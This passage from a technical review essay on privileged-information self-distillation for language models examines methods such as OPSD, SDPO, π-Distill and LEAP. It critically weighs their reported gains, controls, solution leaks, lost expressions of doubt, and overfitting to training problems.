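Qiu and Agarwal also asked whether training with the solution lets a student solve problems it previously couldn't. They trained each model on questions it had failed in all 12 direct attempts. After about 16 passes, the share of questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts had risen by 25 to 48 percentage points.

This measure is generous, because a student that is right 5 per cent of the time has a 34 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts. An automatic grader may also have missed some early successes. Qiu and Agarwal therefore repeated the training on questions where two AI judges confirmed that all 16 direct attempts had failed. Afterwards, the students were right only 3 to 7 per cent of the time when they answered these questions directly, whether or not the teacher had the solution. With thinking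 on, the same students scored 62 to 78 per cent.

Training had therefore not transferred the models' thinking-mode ability to their direct answers on these questions. But the stricter sets had only 60, 24 and 11 questions, which allowed about 30, 12 and 6 weight updates, so more training might have transferred more of it.

### Can a changed target carry more?

The audit includes one sign that the solution can contribute something useful. Purified OPSD, a variant that Shen, Tong and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to remove the part of the teacher's preference that comes from the solution alone. It runs the frozen base model three times on the same response and combines the results:

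$$\text{target}(v) \;\propto\; p_0(v \mid x)\cdot\frac{p_0(v \mid x, r)}{p_0(v \mid r)}$$

Here x is the problem, r is the solution, and every probability also depends on the response so far. The method limits extreme ratios. If a token is likely only because it comes next in the solution, it is likely with or without the problem, so the ratio stays near 1 and the base model's own probabilities determine the result.

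Qiu and Agarwal compared the two methods with both teacher and student in thinking mode. After 100 steps, the three Qwen students trained with ordinary OPSD scored 1.9, 2.6 and 3.6 points below the base model, while those trained with the purified version scored 1.9, 0.7 and 1.6 points above it. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, with the same loss for both methods, the base model scored 55.8 per cent, the student trained with ordinary OPSD 52.4 and the one trained with the purified version 58.5.

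Qiu and Agarwal take the Qwen gains as evidence that targets based on a solution can improve accuracy on new problems. That is plausible, but a comparison with the base model doesn't isolate the solution's contribution. In ordinary OPSD with matching modes, removing the solution makes the loss zero, but in the purified formula it leaves a ratio between the model's predictions with and without the problem, which can still change the student. A purified run without the solution would measure that effect, and one with mismatched solutions would test whether the gains depend on giving each problem its own solution.

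### Expression: does a learned correction appear in use?

For the last stage, Qiu and Agarwal prepared the best corrections they could for the student to learn from. They took responses with a known error, gave the teacher the solution and an instruction for repairing the error, and kept only corrections that reached the right answer and justified their steps. They then replaced some ordinary OPSD updates with fine-tuning on these corrections. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B after 48 updates. The prediction loss is the average negative log probability of the tokens in corrections to 25 held-out questions, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy when no solution is provided.

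| Updates that used corrections | Prediction loss | Continuing after an error (%) | Starting afresh (%) | Five competitions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.414 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 60.4 |
| None (ordinary OPSD) | 0.441 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 60.2 |
| A quarter | 0.404 | 92.0 | 90.0 | 58.9 |
| Half | 0.384 | 89.3 | 91.0 | 56.5 |
| All | 0.361 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 53.2 |

With more training on corrections, the student got better at predicting them. Its loss fell from 0.414 to 0.361, which means the typical probability it gave each token rose from 66 to 70 per cent. But it became no better at recovering from errors. At 8B, every student trained on corrections also recovered less often than the one trained with ordinary OPSD.

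The recovery figures are weak evidence because the base model already succeeded about nine times in ten, and each of the 25 questions changes the score by four points. The seven-point fall on the competitions is firmer evidence of harm. Qiu and Agarwal kept the shortest suitable correction for each question, which may have caused the fall. The share of competition responses that reached the length limit dropped from 2.6 to 0.2 per cent, so the student may have learned to finish early, as Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned students seem to have done.

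The untrained 4B model recovered 96.5 per cent of the time when its prompt included an instruction that described the repair but not the answer.

### How far the stages can be joined

The audit gives a developer a better idea of what to change than a single score could. The teachers already solve many hard problems when given the solution, so a clearer solution is unlikely to help much unless the targets also change. The Encoding results make the targets more promising to work on.

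The targets contained some useful advice, mixed with advice that was useless or harmful. At 135 positions in Qwen3-4B's responses, Qiu and Agarwal compared the student's preferred next token with the target's. Choosing the better of the two with hindsight would have raised the success rate by an estimated 11.3 points. But a critic choosing without hindsight did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.45. Nothing they tried could reliably separate the useful advice from the rest.

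The losses can't be added up across stages either, because the tests had different setups. The Source test used problems that the model had always failed, the Encoding tests used problems that it sometimes solved, and the Expression test replaced OPSD's own targets with fine-tuning on selected corrections. A weak result in the Expression test therefore doesn't show that ordinary OPSD loses information at that stage. To find out, an experiment would need to follow the same solutions through every stage. It would select errors that the teacher can repair, check that the teacher's token probabilities favour the repair, train the student on those probabilities alone, and then test whether the student avoids the same kind of error on new problems.

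## What does a shortcut look like in the trained student?

An auditor may have only the finished student and no way to retrain it. Copied behaviour can still leave traces in what the student writes, what it no longer writes, and which problems it can solve. None of these traces proves a shortcut, because each can also arise without privileged information.

### Mentioning a solution that isn't there

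*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* describes a version of Qwen3-4B that learned from privileged teachers and then took AIME 2025 with only the questions in its prompt. Some of its responses referred to "the given solution". The students' scores had also fallen. Before training, the model solved 66 per cent of the problems at least once in eight attempts. The students whose teachers saw full solutions or plans solved 56 per cent, and the one whose teacher saw a breakdown into subproblems solved 63 per cent. (The test has 30 problems, so ten points is three problems.)

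The researchers also looked for the source of such phrases in the teacher. For this test, the privileged text was a DAG (directed acyclic graph), a chart of the solution's steps with arrows showing which steps depend on which. Wherever teacher and student disagreed strongly about a token, the researchers let the teacher continue the text for a few words. Within 16 tokens, they counted 507 explicit references to the privileged text, such as "checking the private reasoning DAG", and only 64 recognisable corrections, such as "Wait—not necessarily." The teacher had a DAG, so its references to one were true, but the same phrases would be false from a student, which has no DAG.

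*Beyond Absolute Imitation* counts leaks in students' own responses. Its rule-based detector, described earlier, checked 5,000 responses from each of 21 checkpoints and flagged any response that matched at least one rule. With ordinary privileged distillation, it flagged an average of 12.95 responses per checkpoint and 23 at the last one. The paper's own method, AR-OPD, relies mainly on a teacher that sees only part of the solution. With AR-OPD, the detector flagged an average of 7.52 per checkpoint and 18 at the last one.

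The paper reports a 21.7 per cent reduction at the last checkpoint, but the counts are small and differ by only five, which could easily be chance, so the averages are better evidence. In either case, fewer than one response in 200 was flagrant enough for the detector to flag. Both counts come from students of privileged teachers, so they don't show how often the detector would flag responses from a student that never had a privileged teacher.

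It also matters whose text the detector reads. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* describes π-Distill, a method that uses one set of weights as both a teacher with privileged text and a student without it. The researchers searched for ten words and phrases, including "secret", "hint" and "privileged info", and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each occurrence. Leaks in the training transcripts became more common as training went on, with or without this penalty. But when they tested Qwen3-8B as a student, without the privileged text, the listed words became no more common over 300 training steps. An auditor who read only the training transcripts would have wrongly expected the student's leaks to increase too.

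That list would have missed "the given solution" and "the private reasoning DAG", which contain none of its words. It would also have wrongly flagged a shop assistant's description of a shirt with "a hint of blue". Adding "the given solution" would help with maths but cause false alarms in chemistry, where "solution" can mean a liquid mixture. Penalising particular words also encourages the model to use others instead, so a low count after such training is weak evidence that the student hasn't learned a shortcut.

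*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* checks for leaks without a word list by measuring the probability the student gives to the teacher's continuation. In an audit of 15,043 continuations, 91 per cent of the least probable ones, whose tokens had a typical probability below 2 per cent, relied on the privileged text. This check detects leaks in the teacher's continuations before the student learns from them, but it would miss a habit the student has already learned, because the student would no longer give those continuations a low probability.

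### A stray marker

Adhinarta and colleagues found a much more common trace in students trained with OPSD. With thinking off, the student has no thinking block to close, but students of thinking teachers often reasoned at length, gave an answer, wrote the marker that ends a thinking block, and then wrote a clean solution. In one set-up, 69.9 per cent of direct responses contained this marker. The untrained models never produced it, and students of direct-answering teachers did so in at most 6.7 per cent of responses.

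The students had copied the teacher's thinking mode, which Adhinarta and colleagues confirmed by changing the solution and the mode separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average scores on the three competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), over four training runs per condition.

| Teacher | Solution in its prompt | Thinking on (%) | Thinking off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
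| Thinking | Right one | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinking | Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Direct | Right one | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Direct | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Direct | Another problem's | 64.9 | 19.1 |

With thinking off, nearly all the difference between students' scores came from the teacher's mode, and giving the teacher the right solution was no better than giving it a wrong one. With thinking on, every student gained one or two points, even the one whose teacher answered directly without a solution and so had very little to teach. Each score is from the student's best checkpoint, and picking the best of several could by itself produce a gain of that size.

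The last row conflicts with two earlier results. Ichihara and colleagues, and Shrestha and Tessier, both found that Qwen3-8B improved greatly under a direct teacher that had the solution to a different problem. Adhinarta and colleagues found no improvement across four runs. Nobody has explained the disagreement.

### Fewer second thoughts

A student can also learn to leave out what its teacher leaves out, and this puts no telltale phrase in its responses. A teacher that has the solution has little need to write "wait, let me check that". *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model that relies on such checks learns from a teacher that doesn't need them. Each teacher was a copy of its student given the full solution, and the students wrote thinking responses of up to 4,096 tokens in training. The scores are averages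 on the same three competitions, with responses of up to 38,912 tokens.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | 5 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | 1 |

To test the obvious explanation, that the training responses were too short, Kaur and colleagues ran a privilege ablation with the same length limit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Without the solution, the teacher raised the student's score from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent. With the solution, it lowered the score to 35.0. The reference contribution was therefore −4.2 points, which the length limit can't explain because it was the same for both students.

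The harm was greater when the teacher's prompt contained the full solution than when it contained only the final answer. But Kaur and colleagues compared only those two amounts of information, and a solution also differs from a bare answer in style and length. They had no placebo, such as a solution to an unrelated problem. When Li and colleagues trained thinking students on longer responses, unrelated solutions did about as much harm as matching ones.

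Whether the student looks better or worse than the model it started from depends on how long its responses may be. Kaur and colleagues' students matched or beat their starting models with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The advantage shrank or reversed at 32,000 tokens and above, where a model without this training can use the extra room to check and retry. An auditor who tested only short responses would have approved the training. The students learned the privileged teacher's brevity, but they lacked the solution that let the teacher solve most problems in short responses.

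To see how this might happen, Kaur and colleagues looked for *forks*, positions where the most likely next token has a probability below 0.25, so the response could go several ways. In Qwen3-4B's thinking responses, the median share of positions that were forks was about 8.3 per cent when the teacher's prompt had no privileged text and 3.5 per cent when it included the full solution. In a related non-thinking model, the share stayed near 6 per cent whatever the teacher's prompt contained.

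They also scored the same student text with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. In one response that was heading for a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher with the solution gave both words less probability than the student did, and "wait" about 140 times less. In another response, which reached the right answer, it made a "but" more than 300,000 times less likely. These are selected passages, but they show how a teacher that has the solution can penalize a student for signaling a possible mistake.

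The trained students wrote fewer such words. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the larger teacher without a solution, and 2.54 times when that teacher had the solution. The changes were smaller across the five self-taught models, where words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens and words for backtracking fell from 6.45 to 6.29. Kaur and colleagues say that these measurements don't establish what caused the loss of accuracy.

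### Does the missing doubt do the harm?

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, argue that it does, at least in part. They call the habit of writing down doubts "epistemic verbalization" and measure it by counting ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". They first took 100 problems that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model sometimes solved, and gave them to the model with different amounts of help in the prompt.

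| Help in the prompt | Correct (%) | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| The model's own rewrite of the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the model wrote less, and the last column shows that it also used about a third as many expressions of doubt for the same amount of text.

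Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one that it had written without help and one that it had written with the full solution. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent after training on the unhelped responses, and to 20.2 per cent after training on the helped ones. The helped responses also lowered its score on the much easier MATH-500, from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent. Every training example had the right answer, so filtering for correctness would not have prevented this. But the helped responses were also one-sixth as long, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the loss of doubt and how much from the shorter length.

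A more direct experiment used GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others sampled for the same problem. This score is called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two responses out of eight are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.73, and training makes all its tokens more likely. Kim and colleagues changed this for the ten doubt words alone, capping their advantage at −0.5. A "wait" in a right answer therefore became less likely instead of more. The students wrote shorter responses and scored lower than under ordinary GRPO.

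This is the best evidence that the words matter, and Kim and colleagues present it as causal. But the intervention penalises words that are common in good responses, which might do damage regardless of their meaning. Penalising ten equally common neutral words would test that. The drop was also smaller than the drop from self-distillation with full solutions, so either the list omits many expressions of doubt, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or something else contributes.

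Other results also suggest that doubt words aren't the whole explanation. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO and thinking on, the model used fewer doubt words, but its competition scores stayed largely stable. In chemistry, self-distillation reduced doubt words and raised accuracy. A fuller reference doesn't always do harm either. Zhang and colleagues found that students that answered directly in training gained about as much from a complete trace as from a bare answer. A falling count of "wait" is a reason to test a student on hard, unfamiliar problems with plenty of room to write, but it can't replace that test.

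### Practising on the test

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) helped in chemistry but hurt in maths, and Kim and colleagues suspected that the favourable results came from narrow sets of problems. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. In this method, the teacher receives one of the student's own successful attempts at the same problem, plus feedback such as error messages and failed tests.

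The headline result was on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems, where SDPO scored 48.8 per cent and GRPO 41.2. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. It also beat the best comparable model on the public leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5 per cent.

But Hübotter and colleagues had trained on the same 131 problems. They held back half of each problem's test cases (the inputs on which a program must give the right output) during training and used the full set for the final score. This stops a student from passing by handling only the cases it has seen, but the student can still learn the answer to the problem.

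Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half and trained on one half. They ran each method four times for 200 steps. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points.

| Model | SDPO, training problems, same test cases | SDPO, training problems, new test cases | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
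| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of SDPO's gain carried over to new test cases, but none of it carried over to new problems. Adhinarta and colleagues suggest that it carried over to new test cases because all the test cases for a problem check the same specification, so a program that passes the ones used in training usually passes the rest. With about 65 new problems, each problem is worth 1.5 points, so the two Qwen losses are small, but the difference between them and the gains on training problems is large.

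SDPO's original lead also replicated. After 80 steps, about where Hübotter and colleagues had stopped, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps.

The students took all of these tests without the teacher's information, so withholding it could not have exposed answers stored in their weights. Exposing those answers took new problems, as it did with the student that remembered the factors of 8,051.

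Testing on new problems can show that a student failed to generalise, but not why. SDPO differs from GRPO in its loss as well as in its privileged text, so the comparison doesn't show that the text caused the overfitting. To test that, we would need to train a second SDPO student with the demonstrations replaced and test it on the same new problems.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 1 to 512. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. But SDPO students trained on fewer problems lost more accuracy on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. GRPO students improved more with more training problems.

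### Fewer ways to solve a problem

When a student memorises solutions, its attempts at a problem can become more alike. Adhinarta and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write eight programs for each training problem and counted the structurally distinct ones, ignoring differences such as spacing. The model wrote fewer distinct programs after SDPO than after GRPO.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports the same pattern in a path-finding task and in science questions. Average accuracy was competitive, but extra attempts at a problem added little, and the students failed on unfamiliar problems that needed varied strategies. The paper attributes the loss of diversity to the demonstrations, which are sampled from the model itself and so favour what it already does most often.

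Suppose methods A and B are equally good, but a model's correct solutions use A three times as often as B. Ideal reinforcement learning rewards both equally and leaves the ratio at 3 to 1. In self-distillation, three quarters of the demonstrations use A. If seeing a demonstration triples the teacher's odds of using the same method, the teacher's ratio of A to B is 9 to 1 after a demonstration of A and 1 to 1 after one of B. SDPO uses reverse KL, so the best student's ratio is the weighted geometric mean of these two, 9 to the power ¾, or about 5.2 to 1. If the teacher is updated along with the student, as in SDPO, a second round raises the ratio to about 11 to 1, and B gradually disappears.

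Using A every time does no harm on problems where A works, but on a problem where it fails, eight attempts are hardly better than one. Low diversity doesn't prove memorisation, because a student that has learned one reliable method will also repeat it.

### New questions and new subjects

How new do the test problems have to be? Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time, then tested it on held-out questions from all five. The columns for other subjects give the average change from the model before this training.

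| Training subject | Before (%) | SDPO, same subject (%) | SDPO, other subjects (points) | GRPO, same subject (%) | GRPO, other subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | −12.8 | 51.0 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | −16.6 | 68.9 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 59.0 | 73.5 | −7.1 | 76.2 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | −12.5 | 72.4 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | +0.9 | 66.3 | −2.1 |

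Held-out questions did not reveal the problem here. SDPO's science students did well on new questions in their own subject but lost 7 to 17 points elsewhere. Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because the chemistry set's 2,400 questions come in only six types, which differ mostly in surface details, so a new question of a familiar type is a much weaker test than a new programming problem.

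The losses elsewhere may not come from a shortcut in the strict sense. A student can learn real chemistry while damaging its other skills. The physics students, for example, averaged 12.5 per cent on tool use, down from 57.9, and varied widely between runs. That looks more like a general breakdown than reliance on a missing hint.

Adhinarta and colleagues also tried to predict failures on new problems before training finished. They computed the direction in which each method would first change the model's weights, and compared it with the direction that would most improve the model's reward on held-out problems. If the cosine similarity between the two is positive, a small enough step in the method's direction should raise that reward. On the programming problems, Qwen3-8B's similarity was +0.12 with GRPO and −0.17 with SDPO. For the other two models, SDPO's similarity was slightly positive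 but lower than GRPO's.

The measure was less informative on maths. All 24 versions of OPSD tried on Qwen models had a negative similarity. For Qwen3-8B with a thinking teacher, it was −0.16 whether the teacher saw the right solution, another problem's solution or no solution. Yet those three students gained 14 to 25 points when they answered directly. Training still made the model's thinking habits available in its direct answers, even though the first step was in the wrong direction.

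## Can training be arranged so that the mechanism transfers?

Several groups have redesigned privileged training to avoid these failures. Some change what information the teacher gets, some keep its behaviour close to what the student could do, and some filter its signal before the student learns from it. Most report higher scores than ordinary privileged training, but that is a weak test because ordinary privileged training has sometimes done worse than training without privilege. A better test would also compare the new student with one trained the same way without the privileged information.

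### Information the student could find for itself

In the picture for one geometry problem, two chords cross inside a circle, dividing one chord into lengths x and 8 and the other into 4 and 6. By the intersecting chords theorem, the product of the two lengths is the same for both chords, so 8x = 24 and x = 3. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text, got this right in five of ten attempts. In the other five, it used the right theorem but misread the picture, putting x and 4 on the same chord, which gives x = 12.

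*ViCuR* (Tian, Liu et al., 2026) gives the teacher a *visual cue*, a description of what matters in the picture. For this problem, the cue lists which labels lie on which chord, without the theorem or the answer. The ViCuR student solved the problem every time, compared with seven times out of ten for a student whose teacher had answer-based help.

Tian and colleagues argue that a cue adds no hidden information, because the picture and question determine it. But the picture and question also determine the answer, just as 8,051 determines its factors. So the cue must differ from the answer in how much work the student has to do to find it, and reading two labels takes less work than solving the problem.

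ViCuR also gives the student a module that gathers information from the image before the student answers. The cues account for most of the improvement. On a geometry test, replacing answers with cues raised the smaller student's score from 34.1 to 36.9 per cent and the 8B student's from 52.4 to 56.8. Adding the module without the cues raised their scores by 1.2 and 0.1 points.

For students with a larger teacher, Tian and colleagues also ran a control without privileged information. They trained on one collection of geometry problems and tested on geometry questions from two others. The table gives percentage accuracy without the added module.

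| Student and teacher | Test | No privilege | Answer | Visual cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, taught by 8B | MathVista, geometry reasoning | 73.6 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| 2B, taught by 8B | MathVista, geometry problems | 75.0 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| 2B, taught by 8B | DynaMath, plane geometry | 49.2 | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| 8B, taught by 32B | MathVista, geometry reasoning | 84.9 | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| 8B, taught by 32B | MathVista, geometry problems | 86.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
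| 8B, taught by 32B | DynaMath, plane geometry | 61.4 | 61.7 | 61.8 |

In every row, the cue beat both the answer and no privilege, the latter by 0.4 to 5.1 points. This is good evidence that the cues contributed something, although comparison with a placebo (a cue for another picture) would make it stronger.

The results are less encouraging when a model teaches itself. A self-teacher without privilege would be identical to its student, so the base model serves as the control. Over seven tests, the full method raised the 2B model's average from 45.4 to 46.1 per cent but lowered the 8B model's from 60.8 to 59.4. About a third of the 8B student's training responses in the last round still contained the word "Hint", which came from the teacher's prompt. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 48.5 per cent for the 2B model and 65.4 for the 8B model, better than every version of ViCuR.

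Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use visual cues in *VC-OPD*. A large model writes a cue for each question, and they keep it only if that model answers the question correctly and the teacher, given the cue, succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts. The teacher is a copy of the student that has first had some reinforcement learning. They compare cues with three other kinds of privileged text, scoring the teacher by its accuracy on the training problems with the text in its prompt, and the student by its average on science and maths tests without the text.

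| Teacher's extra information | Teacher, 4B | Student, 4B | Teacher, 8B | Student, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.5 | – | 58.0 |
| Worked reasoning | 95.9 | 56.9 | 96.6 | 60.3 |
| Answer | 97.9 | 60.6 | 97.9 | 61.0 |
| General caption | 74.2 | 60.4 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Visual cue | 81.1 | 61.6 | 82.3 | 63.4 |

The best student came from the teacher with the cue, even though the teacher with the answer had the highest score itself. As in Yang and colleagues' ranking experiments, a teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its student will perform.

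These numbers don't show how much the cues contributed, because Wang and colleagues did not test the same teacher without extra information. That control would have been informative, since the teacher's earlier training makes it different from the student. Much of the gain seems to have another source, because the 4B student gained 8.9 points with captions that the large model wrote without seeing the question, compared with 10.2 points with cues. On a test that puts the whole question inside the image, the 4B model's score rose from 30.6 per cent to between 55.7 and 59.4, whichever text its teacher had.

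For text problems, *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies how much of the solution the teacher sees. The teacher is Qwen3-8B and the student is Qwen3-1.7B, both with thinking off. The tests are C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a mixed set of newer tasks.

| Teacher's extra information | C-Eval (%) | LiveBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Steps, carried out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
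| Steps, named but not carried out | 71.3 | 49.8 |
| Brief summary of the hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| None | 63.0 | 39.4 |

For x² − 7x + 12 = 0, a hint might name a step without carrying it out, such as "find two numbers with the right sum and product". Hints like this improved results by 8.3 and 10.4 points over no privilege, while the bare answer made them worse. Such a hint gives the teacher the next step, which the student can often identify from the problem.

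The last row is too low to be a fair baseline because removing the hints also disables part of DOPD's training (explained below). Ordinary distillation from the same teacher, with no hints, scored 65.2 and 40.9 per cent. With the best hints, scores were 6.1 and 8.9 points higher. These gains are still large, in contrast to Shrestha and Tessier's result, in which abstract hints did much worse than full solutions. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues' hints came from GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, which also checked them and discarded the weak ones.

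### A teacher that stays within reach

A teacher can also have complete information but use it sparingly. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, train a language model to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The player types commands such as "go to shelf 1" and has 30 moves to, for example, find a mug, heat it and put it in a cabinet. The teacher, GPT-4o, is also told where everything is. It reads the student's failed games and writes better actions, with a reason for each. The student trains on these corrections, plays again and receives new ones.

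Their method, LEAP, comes with a guarantee about the best student over several rounds. Let V be the average reward per move:

$$V_{\text{student}} \;\ge\; V_{\text{expert}} - H\,(\varepsilon + \gamma)$$

H is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, measured by how well the expert would do afterwards. ε is how far the expert's choices differ from those of the best policy without the hidden information, and γ is a learning error that shrinks with more rounds. Giving the expert more information raises the first term but also raises ε, because the expert starts to act on facts that the student can't infer.

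Choudhury and Sodhi therefore define a *constrained expert*. Write T for the expert's distribution over actions with the hidden information and N for its distribution without it. The constrained expert C is the distribution closest to T among those that stay within a set distance δ of N:

$$C = \arg\min_{Q}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, T) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, N) \le \delta$$

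When the limit binds, the solution is a weighted geometric mean,

$$C(a) \;\propto\; T(a)^{w}\,N(a)^{1-w}$$

with a weight w between 0 and 1 that falls as δ gets smaller. (Choudhury and Sodhi's own formula lacks the scaling that makes the two exponents add up to 1.)

If a phone is on the desk, the informed expert might assign "search the desk" a probability of 0.98 and the uninformed expert 0.6. With w = ½ and all other actions treated as a single alternative, the constrained expert assigns it 0.90. If the phone is in the oven, the informed expert assigns "search the oven" 0.98, but the uninformed expert assigns it only 0.01, so the constrained expert assigns it 0.41. The constraint keeps most of the advice that makes sense without the hidden information and weakens the rest.

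GPT-4o's probabilities weren't available, so Choudhury and Sodhi approximated this with a prompt that lets the teacher use what it knows but not reveal it. In one game, the student was opening drawers one after another while the phone lay on a desk. The teacher corrected it by suggesting a search of the desks, because phones are often found there. Unlike the walker's teacher in the corridor, this teacher demonstrates a search, and the student can repeat the reasoning when it doesn't know where the phone is.

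They then tried five versions of the prompt, ranging from minimal to free use of the hidden information. The student, Llama3-8B, won 65.7 per cent of 134 unfamiliar games before the corrections. After one round, it won 73.1 per cent with the teacher that used the hidden information least, 91 per cent with the middle one and 5.2 per cent with the one that used it most. That last teacher wrote correct actions but justified them with facts the student didn't have.

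The most restrained teacher is the closest to a reference-free control, and the middle teacher beat it by about 18 points. Scores moved by up to eight points between later rounds of training, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is probably real. Training also worked without a strong teacher. When Llama3-8B wrote its own corrections with access to the hidden information, its student reached 91.8 per cent after two rounds, as high as with GPT-4o as the teacher.

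### Training the teacher and student together

LEAP's teacher never changes. π-Distill, the shared-weights method from *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, also trains the teacher, so that it learns to use its privileged text without moving too far from the student. The teacher, T, writes all the training responses, and the environment gives each response o a reward R(o). The teacher's objective and the student's are

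$$J_T = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim T}\left[R(o)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T \,\|\, \bar S), \qquad J_S = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim T}\left[\frac{S(o)}{\bar T(o)}\,R(o)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar T \,\|\, S)$$

and training maximises αJ_T + (1 − α)J_S. A bar marks a distribution that the update treats as fixed. J_T favours responses that earn rewards and that the student might plausibly have written. J_S makes the student more likely to write the teacher's successful responses, and β sets how strongly the two must agree. With α = 1, only the teacher trains directly, but the student can still improve because they share weights.

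The privileged text came from successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1, a larger model. It included that model's actions but not its reasoning, which many companies hide. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The shop and airline tasks simulate customer service, and Qwen3-8B trained on the shop tasks but not the airline ones.

| Training | Travel planning | Shop | Airline |
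|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Imitating the larger model's actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| π-Distill, student only (α = 0) | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
| π-Distill, both (α = 0.5) | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
| π-Distill, teacher only (α = 1) | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

The second row is a close control because, if the privileged text were empty, T and S would be the same distribution, both KL terms would be zero, and the two objectives would have the same gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning. The privileged text therefore seems to have contributed 13 to 17 points in travel planning and 6 to 7 in the shop. Using the same model's successful actions in the usual way, as in the third row, produced a much smaller gain.

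The π-Distill scores may be somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from up to three kinds of privileged text, while the reinforcement learning scores involved no such selection. The airline scores are too noisy to rank the methods.

The experiments also support LEAP's trade-off. Final scores tended to be lower when the privileged text initially moved the teacher further from the student, but training can also fail when the two are too close. When the text listed only the names of the tools the larger model had used, and only the teacher was trained, the teacher learned to ignore the text and became almost identical to the student early on. Training both teacher and student was the most reliable choice, coming last in only one of 16 settings.

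### Filtering what the teacher passes on

AR-OPD, from *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, leaves the teacher alone and changes the target that the student learns to match. It runs the teacher twice on the student's response, once with the full solution and once with only the first half of the reasoning and no final answer. Call the resulting distributions T and P. The target starts from P, the *anchor*, and adds a fraction λ of the *residual*, which is the change that the rest of the solution makes:

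$$\log \text{target}(v) = \log P(v) + \lambda\,\left(\log T(v) - \log P(v)\right) - c$$

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranged, the target is proportional to T^λ × P^(1 − λ). This is the constrained expert's formula, with a half-informed teacher in place of the uninformed one.

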